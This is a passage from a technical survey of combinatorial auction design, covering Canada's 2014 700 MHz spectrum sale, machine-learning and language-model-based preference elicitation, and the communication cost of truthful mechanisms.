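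Canada offered 98 licences in the 700 MHz band, seven in each of fourteen regions. Industry Canada's *700 MHz Spectrum Auction* (2014) reports that ten companies took part, eight of them won 97 of the licences, and the government raised 5.27 billion Canadian dollars. The auction took 108 rounds over 22 business days, and 106 of them were clock rounds.

A set of 98 distinct licences has more than 10²⁹ subsets. Interchangeable licences and limits on how much spectrum one company could hold reduced the number of packages that mattered, but a bidder could have named at most 106 packages in the clock rounds. Because of the clock, the companies could leave nearly all the possible packages out of their reports. Taking part was still not easy, and the government provided detailed manuals, three mock auctions and six weeks of access to the bidding software beforehand.

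According to Industry Canada's *Licensing Framework for Mobile Broadband Services (MBS)*, Bell, Rogers, TELUS and Public Mobile opposed a suggestion to drop the sealed round. Rogers also proposed banning bids on certain combinations of frequency blocks, but Bell, TELUS and two others objected that a ban would give bidders less flexibility.

The three largest winners paid very different amounts, as the table of results in Industry Canada's *700 MHz Spectrum Auction* shows.

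| Company | Licences | Payment (Canadian dollars) | Average per licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers | 22 | 3,292 million | 150 million |
| TELUS | 30 | 1,143 million | 38 million |
| Bell | 31 | 566 million | 18 million |

Rogers' average may be high partly because it won more useful frequencies. TELUS and Bell are easier to compare because their licences covered the same population and included the same number of the less valuable unpaired blocks. TELUS still paid twice as much as Bell. Payments that depend on rivals' losing bids can produce such differences even if every bidder reports fully, so we cannot tell from the totals alone whether missing bids contributed to the difference here.

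The sale avoided the exposure problem, since a company could win only a package it had bid on. Selling 97 of 98 licences also shows that the bids fitted together well. But outsiders cannot tell whether the allocation was efficient, because they don't know what other packages would have been worth to the companies.

### Laboratory comparisons

In a study commissioned by the FCC and published in 2000, the firm Cybernomics compared the agency's item-by-item auction with an ascending package auction. Participants faced four settings, one with no complements and three with progressively stronger ones. As Ausubel and Milgrom report, the efficiency of the item-by-item auction fell markedly as complements became stronger, while that of the package auction hardly changed. But the package auction took about three times as many rounds and raised less revenue in all four settings.

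Ausubel and Milgrom, who favoured package bidding, doubted how far these results would carry over. The complements had a simple structure that made good allocations easy to find. Rounds were short, and participants had no advisers and knew little about one another's values, so they had less opportunity to bid strategically than a phone company would. The 24-licence experiment by Bichler, Goeree and colleagues produced the opposite ranking, with an item-by-item auction achieving the highest welfare. The two studies suggest that the best format depends on how strong the complements are and how many packages bidders have to consider.

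Other designs accept package bids but quote prices only for individual items. One of these, RAD, chooses item prices that add up to each winning bid. Among such prices, it picks those that minimize the largest gap between a losing bid and the total price of its items. Bidders can see from these prices roughly how much more they need to offer. Parkes cites experiments in which RAD was more efficient than item-by-item auctions and finished in fewer rounds than the FCC's format. There is no general proof that it finds an efficient allocation.

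Lahaie and Lubin summarise later simulations and laboratory experiments that also favoured simple prices. Auctions with item prices converged faster than those with bundle prices and were more robust to insincere bidding. These results are compatible with Blumrosen and Nisan's theorem, which concerns what an auction can guarantee for every set of valuations. Personal bundle prices provide a guarantee if bidders respond exactly as the theory assumes, but real bidders tend to look at only a few packages.

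### Item prices in markets with many participants

Simple prices are more promising when no participant is large compared with the market. *Simplifying Preference Elicitation in Local Energy Markets* (Singhal and Mitridati, 2025) proposes a clock exchange for households and businesses that both buy and sell electricity. The owner of an electric car might trade energy in two time slots and offer to adjust the car's charging when the grid needs help. These products depend on one another because they use the same battery. In each round, the owner sees one price per product and names the combination they would like to buy or sell. In simulations where a learned model helped to choose the prices, they settled after about fifteen rounds.

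Exact clearing prices may not exist in such a market, because some equipment can only be on or off. Singhal and Mitridati use a theorem that limits the resulting welfare gap to the most that any single participant could cause. If that amount is 10 and total welfare is 100, the gap could be as large as 10%. With a hundred times as many similar participants, it would be at most 0.1%. A national spectrum sale has perhaps ten bidders, and one of them may want a third of the licences, so the theorem gives the seller little assurance that the gap would be small.

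## Can learned models of bidders reduce the questions?

The query-learning methods described earlier work when the auctioneer knows what form a bidder's valuation takes, such as a short list of XOR bids. A statistical model does not require that knowledge. The auctioneer fits the model to a bidder's answers so far and uses it to predict the bidder's values for all other bundles. The predictions will contain errors, but they can still help the auctioneer decide what to ask next.

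### Asking about the predicted best allocation

Brero, Lubin and Seuken (2019), in *Machine Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions*, built an auction on this idea that uses only value queries:

1. The auctioneer asks each bidder for its values for some randomly chosen bundles.
2. It fits a separate model to each bidder's answers.
3. It solves the winner determination problem with the predicted values, as if they were bids.
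4. It asks each bidder for its true value for the bundle it would win. If the bidder has already given that value, the auctioneer uses the best predicted allocation that gives the bidder a new bundle.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until each bidder has answered a fixed number of questions, for example 500.

In each round the auctioneer also repeats steps 3 and 4 with each bidder left out in turn, because the VCG payments depend on those allocations.

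In the original two-item example, suppose bidder 1 has said that B is worth 3 and the pair 8, and bidder 2 has said that A is worth 1 and the pair 9. The simplest model treats a bundle's value as the sum of its items' values. It predicts that A is worth 8 − 3 = 5 to bidder 1 and that B is worth 9 − 1 = 8 to bidder 2. The allocation with the highest predicted total, 13, gives A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2. The auctioneer asks the bidders for those two values, and they answer 4 and 6. The predictions were too high, but they led to the efficient allocation. With two items the auctioneer has now asked for every value, so the method saves questions only in larger auctions.

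The questions come from a single allocation, so the bundles do not overlap and the bidders can all win the bundles they are asked about. If the auctioneer instead picked each bidder's most promising bundle separately, it might collect high values for bundles that all contain the same item.

An additive model cannot represent complements or substitutes, so Brero and colleagues tested richer models, including a quadratic one that also gives each pair of items a value. Two of the other models predicted values slightly better, but the auctioneer has to solve winner determination hundreds of times during the auction, and this was much faster with the quadratic model, which achieved the highest welfare of the four.

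### Why the outcome depends only on reported values

At the end, the auctioneer discards the models and chooses the best allocation among bundles whose values the bidders have reported. It calculates VCG payments from the same reports. A bad prediction can therefore waste a question, but it cannot make a winner pay more than the value that winner reported for its bundle.

Accurate predictions still matter for welfare. Brero and colleagues prove that with n honest bidders, the auction falls short of the maximum welfare by at most n(d₁ + d₂). Here d₁ is the largest error in predicting any bidder's value for their bundle in the allocation with the highest predicted welfare, and d₂ is the largest such error in the allocation with the highest true welfare. With ten bidders, errors of at most 1 and a maximum welfare of 1,000, the loss is at most 20, or 2%. But the auctioneer cannot check the errors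 without knowing the true values, and Nisan and Segal's bound rules out any useful guarantee that holds for all valuations.

The evidence comes from simulations, mostly with the Spectrum Auction Test Suite, which generates artificial bidders for radio licences. Its largest market imitates Canada's 2014 sale, with ten bidders and 98 licences. In that market, Brero and colleagues' auction reached 96.4% of the maximum welfare with 500 value queries per bidder, compared with 94.2% for a combinatorial clock auction. In a smaller market whose valuations the quadratic model fits exactly, 100 queries were enough to reach 100%, which the clock auction also reached. In a third market, where the quadratic model fits poorly, the clock auction did slightly better.

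### Influencing later questions

A bidder's answers now affect what the auctioneer asks next, which gives the bidder a new reason to lie. In an example adapted from Brero and colleagues, each bidder answers two questions and the auctioneer uses the additive model.

| | A | B | AB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 2 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Bidder 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The auctioneer first asks both bidders about B. If they answer honestly, the model sets the value of A to zero for both bidders and assigns B to bidder 1. Bidder 1 has already given its value for B, so the auctioneer next asks it about the pair and asks bidder 2 about A. The best allocation of the reported bundles gives B to bidder 1 and A to bidder 2. Bidder 1 pays nothing and has a utility of 1.1.

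If bidder 1 claims that B is worth only 0.9, the model assigns B to bidder 2, and the auctioneer asks bidder 1 about A instead. Bidder 1 then wins A, again paying nothing, and its utility rises to 2. Welfare also rises, from 2.1 to 3, but a bidder could misreport in the same way to steer the auction away from a rival's best bundle.

To remedy this, Brero and colleagues let bidders volunteer a few values at the start, so bidder 1 can simply report that A is worth 2. They also keep each bidder's questions secret from the others and ask them in random order, which makes the effect of a lie hard to predict. In their simulations, none of the manipulations they tried raised a bidder's utility. This is encouraging, but it covers only the strategies they thought of. They can prove that honesty is an ex post equilibrium only under two assumptions, neither of which holds exactly: that a bidder cannot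 affect what the others would achieve if that bidder were absent, and that the auction always finds the efficient allocation when everyone is honest.

### Learning from demand queries

Value queries about random bundles are also hard to answer. A phone company, for example, may never have considered the combination of licences it is asked about. *Machine Learning-Powered Combinatorial Clock Auction* (Soumalias, Weissteiner and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses only demand queries, as in the clock rounds of a spectrum auction.

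Their models are neural networks, which compute a prediction through layers of adjustable weights. An ordinary network might predict that a bidder would pay less for a bundle when an item is added to it. The researchers prevent this by never letting a weight be negative, so the predictions always satisfy free disposal. They prove that such networks can represent every valuation with free disposal.

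The auctioneer checks a model against a bidder's answer to a demand query by finding the bundle with the highest predicted utility at the same prices. Suppose A costs 2 and B costs 5, and bidder 1 asks for A. If the model predicts a value of 3 for A and 9 for the pair, the pair has the highest predicted utility, 2 compared with 1 for A. Training treats the difference of 1 as the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. This uses the fact that A was better than every other bundle at those prices, not just that A is worth at least 2.

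The auctioneer then looks for prices at which the modelled bidders would together demand exactly what is for sale, and announces those next. An ordinary clock auction instead raises prices by a fixed percentage, such as 5%. Soumalias and colleagues report welfare gains of around 9 percentage points over the ordinary clock auction, though the gains vary a lot between markets.

### Demand queries first, value queries second

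Some values cannbe learned from demand queries, however many are asked. Suppose two identical licences are for sale at the same price, and bidder 1 values one at 9 and both at 19. Bidder 1 never asks for just one, because whenever the first is worth buying, the second is too. A rival values one licence at 12 and has no use for another. The best allocation gives each bidder one licence, for a welfare of 21, but the auctioneer cannot learn from demand queries that a single licence is worth anything to bidder 1, though one value query would reveal it.

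Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues prove in *Prices, Bids, Values* (2024) that in some auctions, demand queries alone cannot achieve much more than half the maximum welfare, even if bidders also report their values for every bundle they asked for. They propose a hybrid that asks each bidder 40 demand queries and then up to 60 value queries, which it chooses the same way Brero and colleagues' auction does.

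To find out what a model learns from each type of question, they trained networks on 60 answers from a simulated bidder in the Canadian-style market. The table gives the average prediction error on a common scale.

| Training answers | Error on random bundles | Error on bundles the bidder would buy at some prices |
|---|---|---|
| 60 value | 0.052 | 0.236 |
| 60 demand | 0.103 | 0.128 |
| 40 demand, 20 value | 0.037 | 0.044 |

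Random value queries rarely cover the bundles a bidder wants most, so the model predicts the values of those bundles badly. Demand queries concentrate on attractive bundles, but they show how much more one bundle is worth than another rather than what either is worth, and a few value queries can supply the overall level of the bidder's values.

The switch to value queries can mislead the auctioneer. If bidder 1 asked for A at a price of 2, the auctioneer knows only that A is worth at least 2 and counts it as 2, although it may be worth 10. If bidder 1 then says that B is worth 6, B looks better than A, and the auctioneer may give bidder 1 the wrong item. The auctioneer therefore uses the first value query to ask each bidder the value of the bundle it would win if the auction stopped at that point. Without this "bridge bid", welfare in the Canadian-style market fell by 7.3 points at the switch,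 and the auctioneer needed 20 value queries to recover the loss.

The researchers compared the hybrid with three auctions that were also limited to 100 questions per bidder: BOCA, the 2023 demand-query auction and the ordinary clock auction. BOCA is a value-query auction that uses optimistic estimates so that it also explores bundles the model is uncertain about. The table shows the average percentage of maximum welfare each auction lost.

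| Simulated market | Hybrid | BOCA | Learned clock prices | Ordinary clock prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global synergies | 0.00 | not given | 1.77 | 9.60 |
| Local synergies | 0.04 | 0.39 | 8.36 | 17.44 |
| Single region | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Multiple regions (Canadian-style) | 4.81 | 7.77 | 6.94 | 7.53 |

In the Canadian-style market, the hybrid needed only 54 questions per bidder to beat BOCA's final result and 74 to beat the learned clock prices. Asking the value queries before the demand queries lowered the result by up to 5 points. Hwang found a similar benefit from combining the two types of query in simulated portfolio trading, where the hybrid achieved 88% of the maximum welfare and either type alone achieved about half.

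The largest gains come from the simpler markets. In the most realistic one, learned prices improved on ordinary clock prices by only 0.6 points, and the hybrid by 2.7. The ordinary clock auction was also at a disadvantage because it lacked the sealed round, with up to several hundred bids, that real ones add. With 500 queries, Brero and colleagues' version lost 5.8% in the Canadian-style market, only one point more than the hybrid. The hybrid's main advantage there may be that it needs far fewer questions.

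Simulated bidders also make these auctions look easier than they are. They find their favourite bundle among 98 licences without effort or mistakes, whereas people in laboratory auctions tend to consider only a few bundles. The researchers also tuned the hybrid's models separately for each type of bidder in each market. A seller would have to do this tuning before the auction, using artificial bidders, without knowing how closely they resembled the real ones. An auction can make its questions easier by accepting a range instead of an exact value. Brero and colleagues cite later simulations in which a version of their auction that accepted ranges achieved similar welfare.

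### Training a policy to set prices

The auctions above fit new models after every round. In October 2026, Paul Tosta and colleagues introduced FastCombo, which instead learns before the auction. It uses reinforcement learning to train a pricing policy, a neural network that takes the bidders' responses so far and immediately produces the next item prices. The network improves by trial and error on many simulated auctions.

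By training on whole auctions, the policy can learn to ask informative questions. Suppose two bidders want one item, and their values are 2 and 1 with probability 25%, 4 and 3 with probability 35%, or 6 and 5 with probability 40%. The auction ends when the price lies between the two values. A rule that always picks the price most likely to end the auction starts at 5. If nobody wants the item at 5, both lower pairs are still possible, so the rule tries 3 and then, if necessary, 1. This takes 1.85 rounds on average. FastCombo learned to start at about 3.5. This price is slightly less likely to end the auction, but if it fails, whether both bidders or neither want the item reveals their values, so the next price is certain to end the auction. The average falls to 1.65 rounds. With 1,000 possible pairs of values, the first rule can take 334 rounds on average when ten would be enough.

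The main tests were less favourable. They used ten bidders and twelve items from the Combinatorial Auction Test Suite. Each bidder wanted one bundle, and the auctioneer knew which bundle but not its value. The baseline was a Bayesian rule, which updates its probability estimates of the bidders' values after each round and calculates the most promising prices. An auction counted as a success if the item prices supported an efficient allocation within 50 rounds. Such prices do not always exist, so the table also gives the highest possible success rate. The round counts cover only auctions in which every method succeeded.

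| Test market | FastCombo succeeds | Bayesian rule succeeds | Highest possible | FastCombo rounds | Bayesian rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | 68.7% | 71.3% | 72.3% | 6.59 | 3.45 |
| Paths | 95.1% | 95.5% | 97.5% | 7.95 | 4.54 |
| Regions | 94.2% | 95.5% | 96.2% | 4.80 | 3.32 |
| Scheduling | 97.6% | 98.4% | 99.9% | 4.64 | 4.86 |

FastCombo needed far fewer rounds than a method that adjusts prices according to excess demand, which took 16 to 30 rounds even with its step size tuned for each market. But the Bayesian rule needed fewer rounds than FastCombo in three of the four markets. FastCombo's clear advantage was computing time, since it took 5 to 35 milliseconds per auction to choose prices and the Bayesian rule took roughly 300 to 900 times as long. The Bayesian rule still took no more than about half a minute, which hardly matters if bidders need an hour to respond to each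 round but could matter in markets where software does the bidding.

The test auctions also came from the same files as the training auctions, so the results do not show how well the policy would work with unfamiliar bidders. The policy has not been tested on bidders who want several different bundles.

### Language models that answer for the bidder

A bidder may find it easier to describe what it wants in ordinary language than to answer many structured questions. In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) gave each bidder a proxy that uses a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. The proxy talks to the bidder and submits XOR bids to Lahaie and Parkes's auction.

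In the most successful version, the proxy first asks an open question about the bidder's preferences. It then estimates a value for every bundle the bidder has not discussed and reduces each estimate by a quarter to lower the risk that the bidder overpays. During the auction it can also ask value and demand queries.

The bidders were simulated as well. The language model GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions of 27 shoppers, including dollar values for some bundles and a way to work out the rest. The same model answered the proxy's questions as each shopper. The shoppers bid in nine auctions, each with three bidders and six items, such as headphones and tablets, jars of jam, or scooters and bicycles. The researchers counted how many exchanges between bidder and proxy it took to reach 75% of the maximum welfare.

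| Proxy | Exchanges |
|---|---|
| Lahaie and Parkes's learning algorithm | 10 |
| Language model that chooses the questions | about 10 |
| Language model that also estimates missing values | 4 |
| The same, with an open question first | 2 |

The saving therefore came from estimating values, not from choosing better questions. Counting exchanges measures effort only roughly, since a paragraph about one's preferences takes longer to write than a single number. The simulated shoppers also had a written account of their preferences to draw on, which a real bidder may not have. The proxy estimates a value for every bundle, which is easy for 63 bundles but impossible for all the bundles that 98 licences can form.

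Full efficiency still required structured questions. Huang and colleagues tested a proxy that switches to the older algorithm after ten rounds. The proxy got close to a bidder's valuation much sooner than the older algorithm alone, but needed about ten more exchanges to learn the valuation exactly.

*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studies the assignment of university courses. Students don't pay for the courses, but the problem of valuing bundles is the same as in an auction. Each student fills in a standard form and writes one description of their preferences. In the student's place, a language model then answers about 300 questions of the form "which of these two timetables would you prefer?", and the answers train a neural network that predicts the student's values.

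The students were simulated too, with errors on the form that matched those in a laboratory experiment. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, turned each simulated student's numerical values into a written description, and another copy answered the questions, choosing the better timetable 72% of the time. On average, the resulting timetables were worth 19.3% more to students than the ones chosen from the form alone, although 26% of students got a worse one. In the same simulator, having students answer 20 comparisons themselves raised the value by 14.2%. Every course had unlimited places, so the test measured how well the system learned preferences, not how well it handled competition for places.

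The benefit depends heavily on the language model's accuracy. When the researchers replaced the model with random errors at a fixed rate, 70% accuracy raised the average value by 26.5%, 60% raised it by only 4.3%, and 55% lowered it by 14.2%. Asking the model to list the relevant preferences before choosing raised its accuracy from 60% to 72%. OpenAI's o1 model exceeded 80% in a short trial, which the researchers stopped because of the cost. Newer models are likely to make fewer errors than the small ones in these two studies, but they cannot recover preferences that the bidder never mentioned.

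## Does truthful bidding require more communication?

The communication limits in the last few sections assume honest bidders. Self-interested bidders need a reason to be honest, and the auctioneer may have to collect extra information to give them one. If honesty is only an ex post equilibrium rather than a dominant strategy, it may stop being a bidder's best choice when rivals act out of spite or at random.

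### How answering in turn weakens the guarantee

In a sealed VCG auction, honesty is a dominant strategy partly because no bidder can react to another's report. Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrak (2022), in *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design*, show what changes when bidders report in turn. Suppose two bidders compete for one item under the second-price rule, and bidder 2 hears bidder 1's bid before bidding. Bidder 1 values the item at 10. Bidder 2 plans to bid 9 if bidder 1 bids exactly 10, and zero otherwise.

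| Bidder 1 bids | Bidder 2 bids | Bidder 1 pays | Bidder 1's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Bidder 1 does better by lying, so honesty is not a dominant strategy. Honesty is still an ex post equilibrium, because an honest bidder 2 would bid its own value whatever it had heard. Bidder 2's plan in the table is odd, but it does not hurt bidder 2 in either row, since bidder 2 loses the auction and pays nothing. A bidder could use such a plan to punish a rival for a particular answer.

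Nisan and Segal suggest in a footnote that honesty becomes a dominant strategy if the auctioneer bans any sequence of messages that no valuation could produce. This ban would not help here, because the auctioneer sees only one of bidder 2's two possible bids. Either bid could be honest on its own, although an honest bidder could not have both.

Some multi-round auctions keep the stronger guarantee. For example, if the price of a single lot rises steadily and each bidder can only stay in or leave for good, a bidder should stay until the price reaches its value for the lot, whatever the others do. The difficulty arises when, after a bidder's early answer, rivals can still choose among several responses that all affect that bidder's outcome.

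### Payments at the end

If a procedure always finds an efficient allocation, the auctioneer can make honesty an ex post equilibrium with little extra communication. After finding the allocation, the auctioneer asks each bidder what its bundle is worth and pays it the sum of the other bidders' answers. Each bidder's own value plus this payment equals total welfare, so every bidder wants welfare to be as high as possible, which honest answers already achieve.

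In the original two-item example, bidder 1 wins A, which it values at 4, and receives 6. Bidder 2 wins B, which it values at 6, and receives 4. Each ends up with 10, but the auctioneer pays out 10 and earns nothing. With n bidders, it would pay out n − 1 times the welfare.

To recover the money, the auctioneer charges each bidder a fee equal to the highest welfare the others could achieve without that bidder. The bidder cannot influence this fee. Here the fees are 9 and 8, which leaves the usual VCG payments of 3 and 4.

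The auctioneer can calculate VCG payments by repeating the procedure with each bidder left out in turn. Nisan and Segal conclude that this multiplies the communication by at most n + 1, where n is the number of bidders, or by at most eleven with ten bidders. Universal prices can reduce the communication further. If all bidders have gross-substitutes valuations, finding the efficient allocation takes only polynomial communication, and so does the whole VCG auction.

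Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues (2020) explain in *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness* that calculating payments separately does not make honesty a dominant strategy. A rival could behave normally while the auctioneer looks for the allocation, then exaggerate its values in the payment stage if bidder 1 had given a particular answer earlier.

The remedy also fails if the procedure only approximates the best allocation. A lie can then lead the procedure to a better allocation and raise both welfare and the liar's utility, as with the greedy algorithm.

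Whether a bidder can find such a lie depends on what it believes about the others. Nisan and Segal point out that the payments give all bidders the same goal. So if bidders share correct beliefs about how likely each combination of valuations is, the strategies that maximise expected welfare form an equilibrium. But bidders would have to work out these strategies and coordinate on them, which is much harder than answering honestly.

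For some allocation rules, no payments make honesty an equilibrium. Rubinstein and colleagues give the example of awarding an item to the bidder who values it least. They add that many approximation algorithms have the same problem, and extra communication cannot fix it.

### The communication cost of selfishness

Some allocation rules have payments that would make truthful bidding worthwhile, but the auctioneer learns too little to calculate them. *The communication cost of selfishness* (Fadel and Segal, 2009) defines the cost in its title as the extra bits an auctioneer needs when bidders are selfish rather than honest.

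In one example, bidder 1 values an item at 1, 2, 3 or 4, and bidder 2 values it between 0 and 5. Bidder 1 reports its value in two bits, and bidder 2 names the winner with one more. Three bits are enough if both bidders are honest. But bidder 1's price for winning cannot depend on its own report, or bidder 1 would report whatever value made the price lowest. Apart from that report, the auctioneer learns only who should win, so it has to set a fixed price in advance.

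No fixed price makes truthful bidding best for bidder 1 in every case. Suppose the price is 2.5 or less, bidder 1 values the item at 3, and bidder 2 values it at 3.5. Bidder 2 should win, but bidder 1 can claim a value of 4, win, and make a profit of at least 0.5. If the price is above 2.5 and the values are 2 and 1.5, bidder 1 should win but would rather claim a value of 1 and lose than pay more than 2.5 for an item it values at 2.

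The auctioneer can fix this with five bits. Bidder 1 reports its value in two bits, and bidder 2 uses three to say which two whole numbers its value lies between. If bidder 2 says "between 3 and 4", for instance, the price to bidder 1 can be 3.5. Fadel and Segal show that no three-bit procedure can work, so selfishness adds one or two bits to the communication required here.

Truthful bidding can require much more extra communication if we count the average number of bits instead of the worst case. Suppose two bidders' values are random binary fractions with many digits. Both bidders announce their digits in order, one at a time, until the digits differ, and the bidder with the 1 wins. Each round has an even chance of being the last, so the auctioneer finds the winner with at most four bits on average, however precise the values are. But to give bidders a reason to be honest, the auctioneer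 must sometimes learn one bidder's exact value, so the average communication grows in proportion to the number of digits.

Fadel and Segal also prove an upper limit on how much communication truthful bidding can require. A procedure that uses at most b bits has at most 2^b − 1 points at which a bidder might have to speak. The auctioneer can instead ask the bidders to say in advance what they would do at each point. This turns the procedure into a single round, which always reveals enough to calculate suitable payments, provided that such payments exist. The number of bits needed is therefore at most exponential in b, but with b = 20 the limit is already more than a million bits.

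Fadel and Segal did not know whether an ex post equilibrium ever requires such a large increase. Rubinstein and colleagues proved that it can, even with two participants. In their construction, one participant has a private string of, say, 1,000 zeros and ones. The other's preferences concern one position in the string, and the digit at that position helps decide between two neighbouring outcomes on a list. To find the outcome, the participants need to communicate little more than the position. But the payments for the two outcomes must be nearly equal if the digit is 0 and far apart if it is 1. The complete set of payments therefore reveals the whole string, so communicating it takes on the order of 1,000 bits. The example is artificial, with some values as large as 2^1000. Shahar Dobzinski and Shiri Ron independently found a similar example, and another with three participants that does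 not need such precise payments.

The n + 1 limit keeps efficient auctions from needing such extreme amounts of communication, but they can come close to that limit. *On the Communication Requirements of Verifying the VCG Outcome* (Lahaie and Parkes, 2008) compares how many numbers are needed to prove that an allocation is efficient with how many are needed to prove the VCG payments as well. The two counts are the same for a single item, and for different items when each bidder wants only one.

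Truthful bidding can require much more communication when several identical items are for sale. Suppose there are ten items, one bidder values each of them at 10, and ten others each want one item and value it at less than 10. A single price of 10 per item proves that the first bidder should get everything. But that bidder's VCG payment is the sum of the other ten bidders' values, and proving that amount takes ten numbers. In such cases, rerunning the procedure once for each winner, with that winner left out, is nearly the best the auctioneer can do.

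### How well can truthful mechanisms approximate?

A mechanism is a procedure together with its payment rule. Computer scientists call it truthful if honesty is an ex post equilibrium. Qiu takes the best approximations achievable with polynomial communication when bidders are honest, and compares them with those of the best known truthful mechanisms that are deterministic, meaning that they make no random choices.

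| Class | Honest bidders | Best known deterministic truthful mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Gross substitutes | 1 | 1 |
| Submodular | just under 1.582 | order √(m/log m) |
| XOS | 1.582 | order √(m/log m) |
| Subadditive | 2 | order √(m/log m) |
| General | order √m | order m/log m |

With 1,000 items, and ignoring constants, moving from honest bidders to a truthful mechanism raises the factor from about 32 to about 100 for general valuations, and from 2 to about 10 for subadditive valuations.

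Almost all known deterministic mechanisms of this kind apply the VCG rule to a list of allocations fixed in advance. For example, an auctioneer could group 1,000 items into ten fixed lots and hold a sealed VCG auction for the lots. Each bidder would report 1,023 values, and truthful bidding would be a dominant strategy. But a bidder who needed one item from each lot would have to buy all 1,000 items.

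Researchers know very little about whether better truthful mechanisms exist. For general valuations, nobody has ruled out a deterministic truthful mechanism that matches the √m approximation achievable when bidders are honest. In 2020, Sepehr Assadi and colleagues gave the first proof of any gap between truthful and non-truthful mechanisms, but it concerned two XOS bidders and the gap was only a constant factor.

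A later result covers auctions with at least three bidders, where some are subadditive and others each want only one particular bundle. No deterministic truthful mechanism with polynomial communication can beat a factor of 1 + √3, or about 2.73, while a factor of 2 is possible if the bidders are honest and there are few of them. Qiu and colleagues point out that this gap disappears with many bidders, because even with honest bidders no factor better than 3 is then possible.

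### The menus a mechanism offers

Both proofs use an idea from *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation* (Dobzinski, 2016). Once the other bidders' valuations are fixed, any truthful mechanism in effect offers a bidder a menu of bundle prices, as the VCG auction does, and gives the bidder the bundle it likes best at those prices.

Dobzinski defines a mechanism's taxation complexity as the logarithm of the number of different menus it might offer one bidder, which is the number of bits needed to specify a menu. He proves that if the class of possible valuations is rich enough, the taxation complexity is at most the mechanism's communication complexity. The two are about equal except in unusual cases.

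This limits what a truthful mechanism with little communication can do. In a VCG auction with two bidders, every valuation of bidder 2 produces a different menu for bidder 1. With twenty items there are at least 2^184,756 such valuations. A truthful mechanism that uses only 1,000 bits can offer at most 2^1,000 menus, so it must offer the same menu for many different valuations of bidder 2. To prove a limit on truthful mechanisms, it is enough to show that no mechanism with so few menus can achieve a good approximation.

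Menus also help explain why two bidders are a special case. Dobzinski showed that for two bidders and rich enough classes, including XOS and general valuations, any truthful mechanism can be converted into a dominant-strategy mechanism with only a polynomial increase in communication. Roughly, each bidder's valuation determines the other's menu, so the two can identify these menus simultaneously, before either has anything to react to. With three bidders, each bidder's menu depends on the other two valuations together, and those two bidders may need several rounds to work it out. Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrak later proved that the increase in communication can be exponential with three bidders.

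### Deterministic mechanisms with dominant strategies

The distinction matters even for gross-substitutes valuations, which economists usually consider easy. Dobzinski and colleagues prove that with two such bidders, an exactly efficient auction needs exponential communication to make honesty a dominant strategy, but only polynomial communication to make it an ex post equilibrium. This does not contradict the result for two bidders, which does not apply to a class as narrow as gross substitutes.

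When the items are identical and each additional one is worth less to a bidder than the last, accepting a small loss of welfare removes the problem. A dominant-strategy mechanism can then get as close to full efficiency as the designer likes, using a number of value queries that grows only polynomially with n and log m. Dobzinski and colleagues left open whether something similar is possible for gross substitutes with different items.

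In October 2026, Qiu proved that with polynomial communication, a deterministic dominant-strategy mechanism for m items and gross-substitutes bidders cannot achieve an approximation factor better than the order of (m/log m)^(1/7). For XOS bidders the exponent is 1/5. For general valuations the limit is of the order of m/log m, and an existing mechanism achieves it, so that mechanism is optimal among mechanisms of this kind, up to a constant factor.

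The theorem assumes that everyone sees all messages, that a bidder never loses money if all bidders are honest, and that the auctioneer never pays a bidder. It also requires many bidders, because with only two, a second-price auction for the complete set of items already guarantees half the maximum welfare.

The proof starts with a threat like the plan to bid 9 or zero. Suppose a mechanism guarantees at least a fifth of the maximum welfare, and one item matters much more than the rest. Bidder 1 values this item at 100 but would send a different first message if the value were 30. Bidder 2 sends the same first message whether it values the item at 1 or at 1,000, so it can choose how to continue after seeing bidder 1's message.

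| Bidder 1's first message | Bidder 2 then acts as if the item is worth | Item goes to | Bidder 1's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (100) | 1,000 | Bidder 2 | 0 or less |
| False (30) | 1 | Bidder 1 | 70 or more |

The welfare guarantee determines who gets the item in each row. In the second row, bidder 1 pays at most 30, because an honest bidder who values the item at 30 must not lose money, so bidder 1 does better by lying. To prevent this, the mechanism must make bidder 2 reveal something about its value in its first message, before bidder 2 can react. The same holds for every other bidder.

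Qiu then shows that these first messages would contain enough information to find a good allocation. In his hard auctions, each bidder has an exponentially long list of bundles and does not know which one will matter. A short message cannot specify, for every bundle, whether the bidder values it at the normal amount or twice that. The same message could therefore usually have come from a bidder who values the important bundle twice as much. Honesty must be best for that bidder too, so the mechanism has to guarantee that bidder a good result whatever the others do later. The auctioneer can work out from the first messages which bidders have such guarantees and allocate the important bundles accordingly.

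That would be a one-round procedure with short messages, and Qiu proves separately that no such procedure does well in these auctions. The bidders are in groups, and only one bidder in each group puts a high value on the bundle that matters. To identify that bidder in one round, the group would have to send messages almost as long as the lists.

These limits describe how the loss grows in very large auctions. The constants in the proof are so large that it gives no limit for gross substitutes with fewer than 10²⁰ items, or for general valuations with fewer than tens of millions. The proof therefore does not rule out a better mechanism for a sale of 100 licences.

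### What random choices add

An auctioneer can do better by choosing at random among several deterministic mechanisms. If honesty is a dominant strategy in each of them, it remains best even for a bidder who knows which one was drawn. For general valuations, such a mechanism achieves a factor of order √m with polynomial communication, the same as with honest bidders. For XOS bidders, another achieves a factor of order (log log m)². Ignoring constants, that is about 19 for a million items, compared with about 220 for the best known deterministic truthful mechanism.

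Qiu also combines two simple methods into a randomised dominant-strategy mechanism for two submodular bidders. It achieves a factor of 1.618, or about 62% of the maximum welfare on average. No previously known truthful mechanism with polynomial communication had beaten 50% for such bidders.

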